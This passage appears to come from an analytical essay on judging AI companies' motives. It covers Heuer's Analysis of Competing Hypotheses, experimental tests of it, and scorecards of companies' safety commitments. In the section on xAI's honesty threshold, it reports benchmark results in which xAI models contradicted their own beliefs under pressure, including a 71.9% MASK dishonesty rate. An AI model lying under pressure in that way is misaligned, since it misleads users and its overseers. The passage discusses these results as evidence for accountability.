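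Forecasters can reduce the problem by asking about things that a company must disclose. The risk summaries that SB 53 requires are one example, since a missing summary is much stronger evidence of what the company did than the absence of a leak. Where disclosure isn't required, forecasters can estimate the chance that the public would find out about the event before the deadline, and publish that estimate next to the prediction.

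## Hypothesis matrices and warning indicators from intelligence analysis

India's nuclear tests in May 1998 surprised American intelligence agencies, which had reported "no indication the Indians would test in the near term". In *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, the CIA veteran Richards Heuer argued that analysts who report this way confuse a hypothesis that nobody has found evidence for with one that the evidence has refuted. If India was hiding its preparations, analysts should have expected to see no sign of them. Outsiders who judge AI companies have the same problem, because a company that hides a motive might show no sign of it either.

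Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) is Heuer's technique for rating each item of evidence against every hypothesis in a table. He developed it for analysts working on especially difficult problems and published it in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), a book based on articles he wrote for the CIA's internal use between 1978 and 1986. Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, trace his interest in alternative explanations to the case of Yuri Nosenko, a KGB officer who defected to the United States. A string of suspicious events seemed to show that Nosenko was a Soviet plant, and Heuer concluded that the agencies had not tried hard enough to find other explanations for them.

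### The eight steps

1. List the hypotheses, with the help of people who hold different views.
2. List the evidence and arguments for and against each one, including evidence that is missing but should be there.
3. Put the hypotheses across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, and rate how consistent each item is with each hypothesis.
4. Reword the hypotheses where necessary, and remove evidence that does not help to tell them apart.
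5. Rank the hypotheses provisionally by trying to disprove them.
6. Check how far the ranking depends on a few items that may be wrong, misleading or open to another reading.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, and not only the favourite.
8. Name future events that would show that things are taking a different course.

Most people start from the explanation they favour, look for evidence that fits it, and stop when they have enough. Heuer thought this misleads them because most of what they find also fits the rival explanations. He compared such evidence to a fever, which shows that a patient is ill but not with which illness. An analyst using ACH instead rates each item of evidence against every hypothesis before going on to the next item.

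In a worked example with invented evidence, he considers whether Iraq would retaliate after the United States bombed its intelligence headquarters in 1993. Saddam Hussein's public statement fits every hypothesis, because he might promise restraint and then attack, or threaten an attack and do nothing. More frequent radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents are better evidence, since they are more likely if Iraq is planning something.

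Heuer also suggested that analysts could fill each cell with the probability of seeing the item if the hypothesis is true. These probabilities make up a likelihood ratio, so an analyst who uses them can apply Bayes' rule to the table. Most analysts use rougher ratings.

### Counting only the inconsistencies

The usual ratings run from −2 for "highly inconsistent" to 2 for "highly consistent". The analyst then adds up only the negative ones, and the hypothesis with the total closest to zero ranks first. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, show what this can do with five items of evidence:

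| Hypothesis | Ratings of the five items | Sum of negative ratings | Sum of all ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2, 2, 2, −2 | −2 | 6 |
| B | 0, 0, 1, 0, −1 | −1 | 0 |

Hypothesis B wins, even though four of the five items strongly support A and almost nothing supports B. Heuer justified the rule by arguing that anyone can collect a long list of evidence consistent with a hypothesis, while one contradictory item may be enough to reject it. Mandel and colleagues think this misapplies the philosopher Karl Popper's idea of falsification. One black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, but few claims about a particular country or organisation are so absolute, since a company that usually races may still wait once.

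The rule also favours hypotheses that the evidence barely tests. Suppose a critic who suspects capture collects mainly facts about safety tests and release dates. Those facts can contradict the racing hypothesis or the sincere one, but rarely the capture hypothesis, which is about rules and regulators. Capture may then rank first because the critic collected little evidence that could count against it.

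Heuer called the ranking by minuses rough and insisted that analysts make the decision themselves rather than leave it to the matrix. Analysts who agree about the evidence can still rank the hypotheses in opposite orders. Mandel and colleagues imagine three analysts who all think that five items count mildly against hypothesis A and three items count somewhat more strongly against hypothesis B. All three give A a total of −5. The first analyst uses −2 freely, gives B −6 and ranks A first. The second uses −2 for only two of B's items, so the hypotheses tie at −5. The third keeps −2 for extreme cases, gives B −3 and ranks B first.

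### A matrix of company conduct

The table below applies the third step to four things that AI companies often do in public.

| Evidence | Capture | Safety-washing | Racing | Sincere but constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company publishes safety-test results | Fits: regulators may adopt its tests as the standard | Fits: it looks responsible | Fits: publishing need not delay the release | Fits: it wants others to see the risks |
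| It backs a law on AI safety | Fits: the law may burden rivals more | Fits: support is cheap | Fits: the law may not slow it down | Fits: the law binds its rivals too |
| It loosens a danger threshold in its safety framework | Neutral: this is its own policy, not a public rule | Fits: the promise was for show | Fits: the threshold was in the way | Fits: its rivals had no such threshold |
| It hires safety staff | Fits: they can advise regulators | Fits: the announcement is good publicity | Fits: managers can overrule them | Fits: it needs the work done |

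No cell is rated inconsistent, so all four explanations tie at zero. At Heuer's fourth step, the analyst would delete every row. Identifying facts that don't help choose between explanations is perhaps the most useful thing ACH can do for disputes about AI companies, because people on both sides often cite such facts as if they settled the dispute. The ratings are debatable, and a fact that fits all four explanations can still be more probable under some than others, so a forecaster with good probability estimates could learn a little from some of the rows.

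Each row is more informative if it includes a detail that one of the explanations has trouble accounting for. For example, the company might publish test results that frighten customers away, though no law required it to. The law might cost the company more than it costs its rivals. The company might loosen the threshold just before its own model would have crossed it, with no competitor close behind. It might also give its safety staff the power to stop a release. Outsiders can usually find out that a company has hired safety staff, but they seldom learn whether the staff have that power.

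### Indicators and signposts

Intelligence analysts also list in advance the signs, called indicators or signposts, that would favour one hypothesis if they appeared. According to *Indicators or Signposts of Change*, an online guide to the technique, the analyst writes down the competing hypotheses and lists the activities, statements or events to expect under each, preferably with separate lists of signs that a development is happening and signs that it is not. The analyst then reviews the lists regularly, notes which indicators have changed, and judges which hypothesis the pattern fits best. The lists can also "depersonalize" a disagreement by giving both sides the same signs to look for.

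Warning indicators also help people notice slow change. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008) warns that analysts who follow one subject for a long time may miss the importance of small steps, and recommends indicators for this reason. Safety frameworks can also change a few sentences at a time, and a reader who compares each version only with the previous one may never see how much the company has given up.

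Analysts can check an indicator by treating it as a row in a matrix and asking whether it would also appear under the other hypotheses. For example, "cuts its safety testing short" is a poor indicator of racing, because a constrained company might also do that if a rival were close. "Cuts its safety testing short when no competitor is close" is a better indicator because it excludes that case.

Heuer wanted analysts to name future signs in advance partly to make it harder for them to explain those signs away later. That is also the purpose of preregistration, but a registered prediction has a deadline, a probability and resolution criteria (a written rule for deciding whether it came true), and an indicator list needs none of these. Without a deadline, a critic who expects a company to cut its testing short can go on expecting it indefinitely. Without a probability, nobody can say how much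 the sign, or its absence, should change anyone's mind. Without resolution criteria, the company and its critics can look at the same test schedule and disagree about whether the sign has appeared.

Analysts may also revise their lists of indicators as they go. That makes sense when the aim is early warning, but it would let a critic add a sign after seeing it. A forecaster could turn the indicator about testing into a prediction by writing that there is a 30% chance the company will report, before 1 July 2027, that it gave outside testers less time with its newest flagship model than with the previous one.

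### Tests of ACH on intelligence analysts

After the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the intelligence failure over Iraq's supposed weapons, a 2004 law required American intelligence agencies to use structured techniques, a group of methods that includes ACH. The Defense Intelligence Agency's primer called the basic ones "the best first line of defense" against common biases, and Heuer described ACH as a "proven process". But RAND, a research organisation that reviewed the techniques, found that the agencies had made little effort to learn whether they improved analysis. Mandel and Tetlock report that in 2010, when members of an online forum suggested testing ACH by experiment, Heuer doubted that it was necessary. He wrote that if a test did not copy exactly how the agencies use the method, he would be inclined to "ignore it and stick with my common sense judgment".

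Mandel and colleagues ran such a test with 50 British intelligence analysts. Half of them, chosen at random, had just received training in ACH and had to use it. The others could work as they liked and received the training afterwards. All of them read about a man from an invented region with four tribes, which made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the population. They learned twelve facts about him, such as that he was employed and did not practise a religion, and how common each characteristic was in each tribe. They then estimated the probability that he belonged to each tribe. The researchers used Bayes' rule to calculate the correct answers as 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%, assuming that the twelve characteristics were independent within each tribe.

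| Measure | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error in the probabilities (0 is perfect) | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Sum of the four probabilities (should be 1) | 1.77 | 1.54 |
| Correlation with the correct ranking of the tribes | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Correlation with how useful each fact really was | 0.68 | 0.17 |

The analysts who used ACH made slightly larger errors, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = .14). The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from errors 0.02 smaller with ACH to errors 0.11 larger, so the experiment does not prove that ACH does harm, but it makes a large benefit unlikely. Both groups did better than random numbers, which had a mean error of 0.33.

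The large difference is in the last row. Analysts who used ACH were much better at recognising which facts were useful, but this did not make their probabilities more accurate. Analysts without ACH who recognised the useful facts also tended to make smaller errors, but in the ACH group the two were almost unrelated. Mandel and colleagues speculate that rating the evidence row by row helps analysts see what matters, but that they lose this advantage when they add up the minuses.

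The groups may have worked more similarly than the researchers intended. In *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) studied the notes the same analysts made during the task and found that the ACH group had not followed all the steps. Most of that group counted supporting evidence as well as contrary evidence, while 80% of the untrained analysts drew a matrix of their own accord. The comparison therefore measures the effect of an agency teaching ACH and telling people to use it, more than the effect of following the method exactly.

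A later experiment used vaguer evidence, closer to what analysts see at work. In *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, Karvetski and Mandel (2020) asked 227 Canadian graduates to judge whether graffiti suspects were gang members or street artists. The evidence used terms such as "likely" and came from informants with different reliability ratings. Participants first gave the probabilities they took these terms to mean, so the researchers could check whether the participants' later judgments agreed with those numbers.

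ACH did not improve this agreement. Participants who used it were also slightly less consistent when they judged two cases with the same structure (p = .051), and they gave uninformative evidence about 30% as much weight as fully informative evidence. At that rate, three informants who are no more accurate than a coin toss could almost cancel out one who is completely reliable. The researchers did not measure that weighting in the control group, so people who don't use ACH may make the same mistake. The cases had no correct answers, so the experiment could test only whether people's judgments were coherent, not whether they were accurate.

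### Confirmation bias

Heuer designed ACH largely to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. In *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004), 24 employees of a research company studied the explosion that killed 47 sailors on the battleship USS Iowa in 1989. They read 60 items of evidence in four batches and, after each batch, said how confident they were in three explanations. Half also rated the evidence in an ACH matrix as they went.

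The participants hardly ever mistook evidence against an explanation for evidence in its favour, but they showed bias by rating supporting evidence as stronger when they already believed the explanation. Among people with no experience as analysts, the correlation between prior belief and later ratings was 0.77 without ACH and 0.19 with it. ACH made no significant difference among experienced analysts. Each group had only five to seven members, so these figures are very uncertain. Paul Lehner and his colleagues published the experiment in 2008.

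The finding about weight is relevant to disputes over AI companies. A critic and a defender may well agree that a delayed release counts in the company's favour, but the critic will give it much less weight than the defender does. This is another reason for both to publish their likelihood ratios in advance.

Later and larger studies give ACH little support. According to Karvetski and Mandel, Martha Whitesmith found in 2019 that the method reduced neither confirmation bias nor the effect of the order in which people received evidence. In a 2020 experiment by Enide Maegherman and colleagues, 191 law students chose which further evidence to collect about a suspect. Students trained in ACH and students who had only read about bias both preferred questions that might clear the suspect, and only about a third of the ACH group said they had used the matrix.

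Professional analysts may need less protection from this bias than Heuer supposed. Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, gave 62 Dutch military analysts and cadets tasks that revealed how they weighed evidence. About 66% balanced supporting and contrary evidence, 19% relied only on supporting evidence, and 15% relied only on contrary evidence, as ACH prescribes. When the researchers changed the credibility of the evidence, 98% of the balanced group correctly changed their conclusion. Only a third of those who relied on contrary evidence did so, although that group had just nine people.

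The same paper reports a test of the table's layout on 161 university students and staff. With the usual ACH layout, which puts hypotheses across the top, 62% chose the answer that supporting evidence alone would suggest. The figure was 39% with hypotheses down the side and 67% with plain text. The result comes from a single task with two hypotheses, but anyone making a matrix can easily put the hypotheses down the side.

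### Transparency, ranking and group work

Supporters of ACH can answer that it is meant to rank hypotheses, record the reasoning, and give a group something to work on together, not to calculate exact probabilities. Mandel and colleagues tested the claim about ranking, which is the easiest to check. The correlation with the correct ranking was 0.29 with ACH and 0.24 without it. Both correlations are poor, and there is no real difference between them.

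The claim about transparency is stronger. Heuer wrote that a matrix leaves an "audit trail", which people who disagree can use to find where they differ. If Anthropic's critics and defenders had filled in matrices for the same ten events, they would at least know which cells to argue about. But the usual ratings make a poor record because Heuer's method does not define "consistent", so two people could write the same rating and mean different things. Mandel and Tetlock point out that one analyst may take the word to mean the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, another the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence, and a third how well the two seem to match. Putting a probability in each cell, as Heuer himself suggested, would fix this.

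There is less evidence about group work. Dhami and colleagues (2024) repeat Heuer's claim that ACH helps analysts exchange ideas, and they recommend testing different layouts on groups. An experiment by Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin (2020) counts somewhat against the claim. Participants judged probabilities before and after using ACH, and the average of their judgments was more accurate before. This difference grew as more people were included in the average. But the participants did not discuss the evidence, and Heuer expected the benefit to come from discussion.

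### Correcting and averaging probabilities

Mandel and colleagues had more success using simple arithmetic to correct the analysts' answers afterwards. Everyone belonged to exactly one of the four tribes, so each analyst's probabilities should have added up to 1, but they usually added up to much more. The researchers replaced them with the nearest set that added up to 1. For example, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 add up to 1.2, and taking 0.05 from each gives 0.15, 0.25, 0.35 and 0.25. The correction reduced the mean error from 0.23 to 0.15. Averaging the corrected answers of all 50 analysts reduced it to 0.09, a total reduction of 61%. Averaging only three analysts' answers gave most of the benefit of averaging all 50.

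The researchers warn against reading too much into this, because averaging reduced the error about as much when they used random answers. Random guesses are often far too high or too low, and their average is closer to the truth only because it lies somewhere in the middle. The ranking of the tribes is better evidence that the analysts knew something, because it improved steadily as the researchers averaged more real answers but not when they averaged random ones.

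Someone who gave each tribe 25% would have had a mean error of 0.135, lower than the typical analyst's even after correction. Someone who ignored all twelve facts and used the tribes' shares of the population would have had an error of 0.095, almost as good as the corrected average of 50 professionals. Those shares were the base rates in this task, and the eight steps of ACH do not include looking for base rates.

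If a forecaster considers four explanations of a company's conduct and gives capture 50%, safety-washing 40%, racing 60% and constraint 30%, the total is 180%. Dividing each number by 1.8 corrects them to about 28%, 22%, 33% and 17%. This correction is valid only if the explanations exclude one another, so a forecaster who believes the company has mixed motives must first list the mixture as a separate hypothesis.

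Agencies can also correct forecasts for habitual caution. In earlier work, Mandel and Alan Barnes found that intelligence analysts' strategic forecasts were underconfident, and that moving the probabilities closer to 0% or 100% removed much of the bias. This correction requires a record of past forecasts and outcomes. Without one, nobody knows whether people forecasting what AI companies will do are underconfident or overconfident, and adjusting their probabilities in the wrong direction would make the forecasts less accurate.

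### From invented tribes to AI companies

The tribe experiment could measure accuracy because its designers knew the right answer, which nobody has for the motives of Anthropic or OpenAI. Supporters of ACH can also object that real analysts rarely receive precise and truthful statistics. Mandel and colleagues accept that the task was unrealistic, but see no reason why a method that fails on an easy problem should succeed on a harder one.

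The reply is reasonable about weighing evidence. It is weaker for the first step of ACH, coming up with hypotheses. Participants in the tribe, graffiti and battleship experiments were given the hypotheses, so the results could not show whether the method helps people think of explanations they would otherwise miss. The worst mistakes about AI companies may happen at this step. Someone who explained OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra without considering ordinary quality control would have made a mistake before rating any evidence.

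A matrix is therefore most useful for drafting a register. Critics and defenders can use it to add missing explanations and to drop observations that fit every explanation, since recognising useful evidence is the only task ACH clearly helped the British analysts with. For the remaining observations, they should write probabilities instead of pluses and minuses, combine them with Bayes' rule, and average the results over several people.

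In the tribe experiment, the analysts had to assume that a truth serum had made the man answer honestly. AI companies write much of the evidence about themselves, so deception needs to be considered separately. Heuer suggested adding a scale for how easily someone could conceal or fake each item, and how much they would gain by it. A company's blog post about its safety culture would rate poorly on that scale compared with an outside tester's report that the company could not edit.

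## What scorecards of company commitments have measured

A forecaster estimating how likely an AI company is to keep a promise can start from the base rate, which is how often companies have kept similar promises. In the experiment with the four tribes, base rates alone were almost as accurate as the corrected average of 50 analysts. Nobody publishes base rates for the conduct of AI companies, but several groups have scored what the companies promised, disclosed and did, and a forecaster can use those scorecards to estimate base rates.

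### Public evidence for the White House commitments

Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments on AI to the White House. Researchers later split these into 30 yes-or-no criteria and searched for public evidence that each company had met them by the end of 2024. On average, the companies met 53% of the criteria. OpenAI met the most, 83%, and Apple the fewest, 13%.

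Some indicators were much easier to meet than others. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps advertise the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic received credit for sharing information with the government, and no company received credit for helping citizens understand the technology. The average score for watermarking and tracing AI-made content was 92%, partly because half the companies made no models that produce sound or images and received most of those points automatically.

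A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, so it doesn't show that a company broke a promise. This matters most for the security of model weights, because a company with excellent security has good reasons to keep the details private. That commitment had the lowest average score of the eight.

The researchers give the average score for weight security as 17% in their summary and 22.9% in their results. The average is 22.9% if Palantir meets all three security indicators, as in their full table of scores. If Palantir met none, the average would be 17% and eleven companies would score zero, as in the summary. The researchers probably rescored Palantir and did not update every figure, so 22.9% is the better figure to use.

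A positive score doesn't prove that a company kept its promise either. The researchers gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company also did something that worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting abuse material there.

### Grades from a panel of experts

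The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) depends more on expert judgement. Seven reviewers, most of them academics, graded nine companies in six domains, including risk assessment and governance. The institute gave them evidence on 37 indicators, collected up to 3 June 2026. Each reviewer graded only the domains they knew well and decided how much each indicator should count. The institute then averaged the grades.

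| Company | Grade, winter 2025 | Grade, summer 2026 | Score, summer 2026 (maximum 4.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | not graded | F | 0.33 |

Four companies received lower grades than in the previous edition, but a small change in score can move a company across a grade boundary. The institute's table appears to round grades down, and a C+ starts at 2.3, so OpenAI missed it by 0.02. The text of the same report gives OpenAI a C+. A judge could therefore mark the registered prediction "OpenAI's grade will fall" right or wrong, depending on whether they used the table or the text.

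The index also changed between editions. The institute kept 35 indicators and added one on safety incidents and one on military use, and one reviewer was new. The institute also surveys the companies and counts whether they answer as an indicator. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered in 2026. xAI did not, for the first time since the first edition, which may explain a little of its fall.

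The institute acknowledges that the index relies mainly on public information, so it often can't distinguish a company with poor safety practices from one that discloses little. The institute has to assume that companies' official reports are truthful because it can't verify them. It also says that focusing on what it can document may undervalue safety culture, and that reviewers' backgrounds affect their judgement. One reviewer, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, wrote on the Future of Life Institute's website that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so".

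### Wording that leaves the decision open

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit, scored only what companies had written. They read the frameworks of the same twelve companies that METR had counted and scored them from 0% to 100% on each of 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%.

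These scores are low partly because the standard is high. Aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their practices, and Stelling and colleagues call their criteria aspirational. A framework that combined the best existing passage on each criterion would score only 51%.

They also found, more usefully for forecasting, that vague commitments make it hard to predict what a company will decide or to establish afterwards whether it kept its word. Most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps, including a pause, and describe the risk a company will accept with words like "severe" that they don't define. A promise to consider a pause gives a forecaster almost nothing to test, because a sincere company and a racing one would both keep it.

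Two companies revised their frameworks during the study, and both weakened some of their commitments. In its February 2025 draft, xAI promised to notify law enforcement immediately of certain threats, but in the August version it said only that it "may notify" them. Google DeepMind's older framework set a danger threshold at AI that substantially speeds up AI research, for example by doubling the pace of 2020–2024. The newer one refers to "historical rates" and drops the number. It also lets the company justify a release by comparing the added risk with that of its competitors' models.

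Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes and note that a company may rewrite a public document without changing what it does internally. In 2026, by contrast, Anthropic explained at length why it dropped its promise to pause unilaterally.

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that four of the leading companies had weakened their promises to pause. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Some of the revised promises depend on what competitors do. The "sincere but constrained" explanation predicts this, but such promises would also suit a company that is racing.

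### Agreement between scorers and between scorecards

Two of the researchers who scored the White House commitments rated all 480 combinations of company and indicator separately. They agreed on 363 of them, or 75.6%. Some of that agreement is luck. If each said yes about 53% of the time, two people answering at random would both say yes in 0.53² of cases and both say no in 0.47², which adds up to 50.2%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

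κ = (0.756 − 0.502) / (1 − 0.502) ≈ 0.51

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The researchers called their kappa of 0.51 substantial, though statisticians usually call that moderate. They blamed much of the disagreement on the wording of the commitments. The whole team then discussed each disputed item and agreed on a score. The final scores should therefore be more reliable than the initial scores, but nobody has measured by how much.

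The other two scorecards have no comparable figure. The Future of Life Institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential. At SaferAI, one researcher scored three of the four parts of the frameworks, another scored the fourth, and two more checked the results. They published the reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can dispute any of them. Some numbers in the governance part differ between the discussion and the table. G42, an Emirati company, has 42% in the discussion and 38% in the table, and OpenAI has 39% and 35%. Differences of a few points between companies should therefore carry little weight.

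The scorecards rank the largest American developers in nearly the same order.

| Company | White House commitments met | Future of Life Institute score | SaferAI framework score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 2.66 | 34% |
| OpenAI | 83% | 2.28 | 33% |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 77% | 2.01 | 20% |
| Meta | 67% | 1.32 | 21% |
| xAI | not scored | 0.65 | 16% |

Among the four companies in all three columns, the first and second rankings differ only in the order of Anthropic and OpenAI, and the second and third only in the order of Google DeepMind and Meta. This is weak evidence that the scorecards measure the same thing, because two random orderings of four companies would be at least this similar one time in six. The last two columns are also not independent, because the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of SaferAI's evidence for the part of its index that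 covers frameworks.

Scorecards rank Google DeepMind and Meta differently. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard run by Zach Stein-Perlman, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, according to Stelling and colleagues, whose own scores put Meta one point ahead. They explain that Meta's framework describes specific ways its models might cause a catastrophe and makes firmer commitments to monitor models after release, while Google DeepMind's uses "may" and "if deemed necessary" more often. The other scorecards also count safety research and the reports companies publish with their models, which helps explain why the rankings differ.

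The scores differ between columns even more than the rankings do. OpenAI scores 83% in one column and 33% in another because the first measures whether there is any public sign of a step, and the second compares its framework with a nuclear operator's. Critics can therefore accurately cite the lower score, and defenders the higher one.

### xAI's honesty threshold

Scorecards mostly grade what companies publish. A few people also track whether companies follow their own rules when they release a model. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, keeps a public tracker called Watchtower. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* uses it to describe several disputed releases, including OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, where the dispute is over how to read a single clause.

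In its *Risk Management Framework* of 20 August 2025, xAI (2025) made a dishonesty rate of less than 1 in 2 on the MASK benchmark a criterion for deploying its models. MASK compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie. The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model has a consistent belief and contradicts it. xAI had promised the framework within three months of a February draft but took about six.

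xAI published its *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) six days later. The model, which writes software, had a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. xAI wrote that it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant, so the result did "not currently pose serious concerns". It added that the model was less capable than its main model, Grok 4, in areas such as biology and hacking, and that the overall risk was therefore low.

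xAI's defence has something to it, since it had tested the model without the software tools that programmers use it with, so 71.9% may not describe how the model behaves in coding work. But the framework makes no exception for coding models. The same model card also explains that xAI ran the test because people could use the model for general chat. The strongest defence is one that xAI did not make: its framework describes its thresholds as ones the company "may utilize". If that sentence governs the rest, no release could ever break the rule.

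Stein-Perlman wrote in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* that xAI had not directly acknowledged breaking its framework. He also thought the rule it broke was bad, because MASK has "almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment", the danger that a powerful AI system pursues harmful goals of its own. xAI had not replied when he republished the criticism a week later. If he is right about the rule, breaking it did little harm, but it still shows how the company treats its rules.

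xAI's next framework is better evidence of its motive than the release itself. If xAI sincerely believed that the threshold should not apply to coding models, it could have written that into the new version, but the December 2025 framework kept the threshold exactly as it was. That is easier to explain if the rule was for show, or if nobody at the company was paying much attention to it. Critics and defenders usually leave out this fifth explanation, carelessness.

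A later xAI model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, met the criterion by one percentage point. Gallagher writes that it had an "honesty rate of 49%", just below the threshold, but that figure was its dishonesty rate. The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy* gives dishonesty rates of 0.49 for this model, 0.46 for the version that answers without reasoning first, and 0.43 for the older Grok 4.

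### Google's Deep Think update

The second case is less clear. On 12 February 2026 Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model reasons for longer. The update scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for the ordinary Gemini 3 Pro. According to Gallagher, Google's framework requires new risk evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

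The Midas Project asked whether Google had published any safety evaluations of the updated Deep Think. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the evaluations of that model applied. When the group asked again, Google added that it had run further safety evaluations and that, according to these, it could safely release the model. Gemini 3.1 Pro came out a week after the Deep Think update, and Google published a separate model card for it. Gallagher takes this as a sign that the updated Deep Think had been running on the new model, and that for seven days the public used a model whose evaluations nobody outside Google could read.

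That is an inference, and Google's first answer contradicts it. Some of the jump in the score may come from the longer reasoning. Even if the inference is right, the clause Gallagher quotes is about carrying out evaluations, and Google says it carried them out. Whether it should have published the results on the day of release is a separate question. A forecaster who had registered "Google will break its evaluation commitment" would have no agreed way to settle the prediction, but "Google will release a model card on the same day as its next major update" would have been easy to judge.

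Neither case alone gives a base rate, because trackers record releases that look like violations and nobody reports the many times a company followed its rules. To find out how often xAI ignores its threshold, a forecaster would have to list every model xAI released while the rule was in force and look up each result.

Counts of violations also penalise companies that make clear promises. Critics could show that xAI had broken its commitment because it had published a number. A company that promises only "appropriate" safeguards can keep a clean record on Watchtower indefinitely.

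### What the scores leave out

None of these groups chose its criteria to distinguish between explanations of a company's motives, and many of the criteria can't do so. For example, a company earns points in the Future of Life Institute's index for publishing a policy that protects whistleblowers. Suppose that 90% of sincere companies and 80% of safety-washing ones would publish such a policy. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.1, which would raise someone's confidence that the company is sincere from 50% to only 53%.

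How a company treats employees who complain is better evidence, and the same index includes some. The reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not treat whistleblowers as their written policies said they would. For instance, they objected that Meta had enforced an agreement forbidding criticism of the company. A forecaster interested in motive should look for items like this one, in which the scorers compared what a company promised with what it did.

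Disagreements about policy can also be mistaken for evidence about sincerity. The index scores companies partly on whether they have endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe. A company might refuse because it is racing its competitors, or because it honestly believes that a careful developer should build superintelligence first. Amodei has argued for a view close to the latter.

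Companies may also learn from scorecards what to write. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that public assessment could encourage strong commitments made mainly for reputation. A company could score 51%, compared with the median of 18%, by copying the best passages from other companies' frameworks, without hiring anyone or delaying anything. On 24 of the 65 criteria, the highest score went to a company outside the five leading developers. Those companies may have better ideas, or they may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they are less likely to have to keep them. SaferAI itself helped to write the framework of G42, which came third. The researchers disclose this, and it need not have biased their scoring, but a company that consults its graders will learn what they are looking for.

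Scorecards can still help in judging motive. For example, a company's score for written policy might rise over several editions while its record of following the policy stays the same. That pattern is more likely if the company is safety-washing than if it is sincere, and a forecaster could register it as a prediction in advance.

### Turning a scorecard item into a base rate

A score such as 53% averages unrelated items, so it isn't the probability of any event. The forecaster has to pick one item and restate it as an event, such as a developer publishing safety evaluations of its flagship model. One of the 30 White House indicators is close to this, and 5 of the 16 companies met it: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

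The next decision is which companies to count, and it can matter more than all the later corrections combined. Many of the 16, such as Adobe and Salesforce, are not leading developers of AI models. Six belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, and all of those except Microsoft met the indicator.

With so few companies, the raw share is too extreme an estimate. If 5 out of 5 had met the indicator, the raw share would give the sixth a 100% chance of meeting it. A common remedy is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so that k successes out of n give an estimate of (k + 1)/(n + 2).

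| Companies counted | Met the indicator | Raw share | Adjusted share | 95% interval for the raw share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 signatories | 5 | 31% | 33% | 14% to 56% |
| Members of the Frontier Model Forum | 5 of 6 | 83% | 75% | 44% to 97% |

The intervals (calculated by Wilson's method, which suits small samples) understate the uncertainty. The method requires independent draws from a larger population, but the companies watch one another and sometimes adopt the same practice at the same time.

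Scorers also make mistakes. If two scorers err independently and equally often, they will agree whenever both are right or both are wrong. An agreement of 75.6% then implies that each is wrong about 14% of the time, because 0.86² + 0.14² is roughly 0.756. If e is the error rate and q the observed share, the corrected share is

p = (q − e) / (1 − 2e).

With an error rate (e) of 14%, the 31% in the table becomes 24% and the 83% becomes 97%. This correction is too large, because the team discussed its disagreements before settling the scores. An error rate of 5% would give 29% and 87%.

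A larger error arises because companies don't disclose everything they do. The scorecard's rate counts only public evidence, so it suits predictions about what a company will publish but is too low for predictions about what it does in private. About 23% of the weight-security indicators had public evidence behind them. If only half of the companies that take such a measure disclose it, the true rate would be about 46%. Nobody knows what share disclose, so a forecaster should give a range.

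Finally, a scorecard shows companies' status on one date, so its results have to be converted to a rate before they can inform a prediction about a period. By June 2026, five of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index had published frameworks, and four of those five had weakened their promises to pause. The adjusted share is 5/7, or 71%. The frameworks had been public for about two years on average. If the risk of weakening was the same each year, the annual risk r satisfies (1 − r)² = 2/7, which makes r about 47%.

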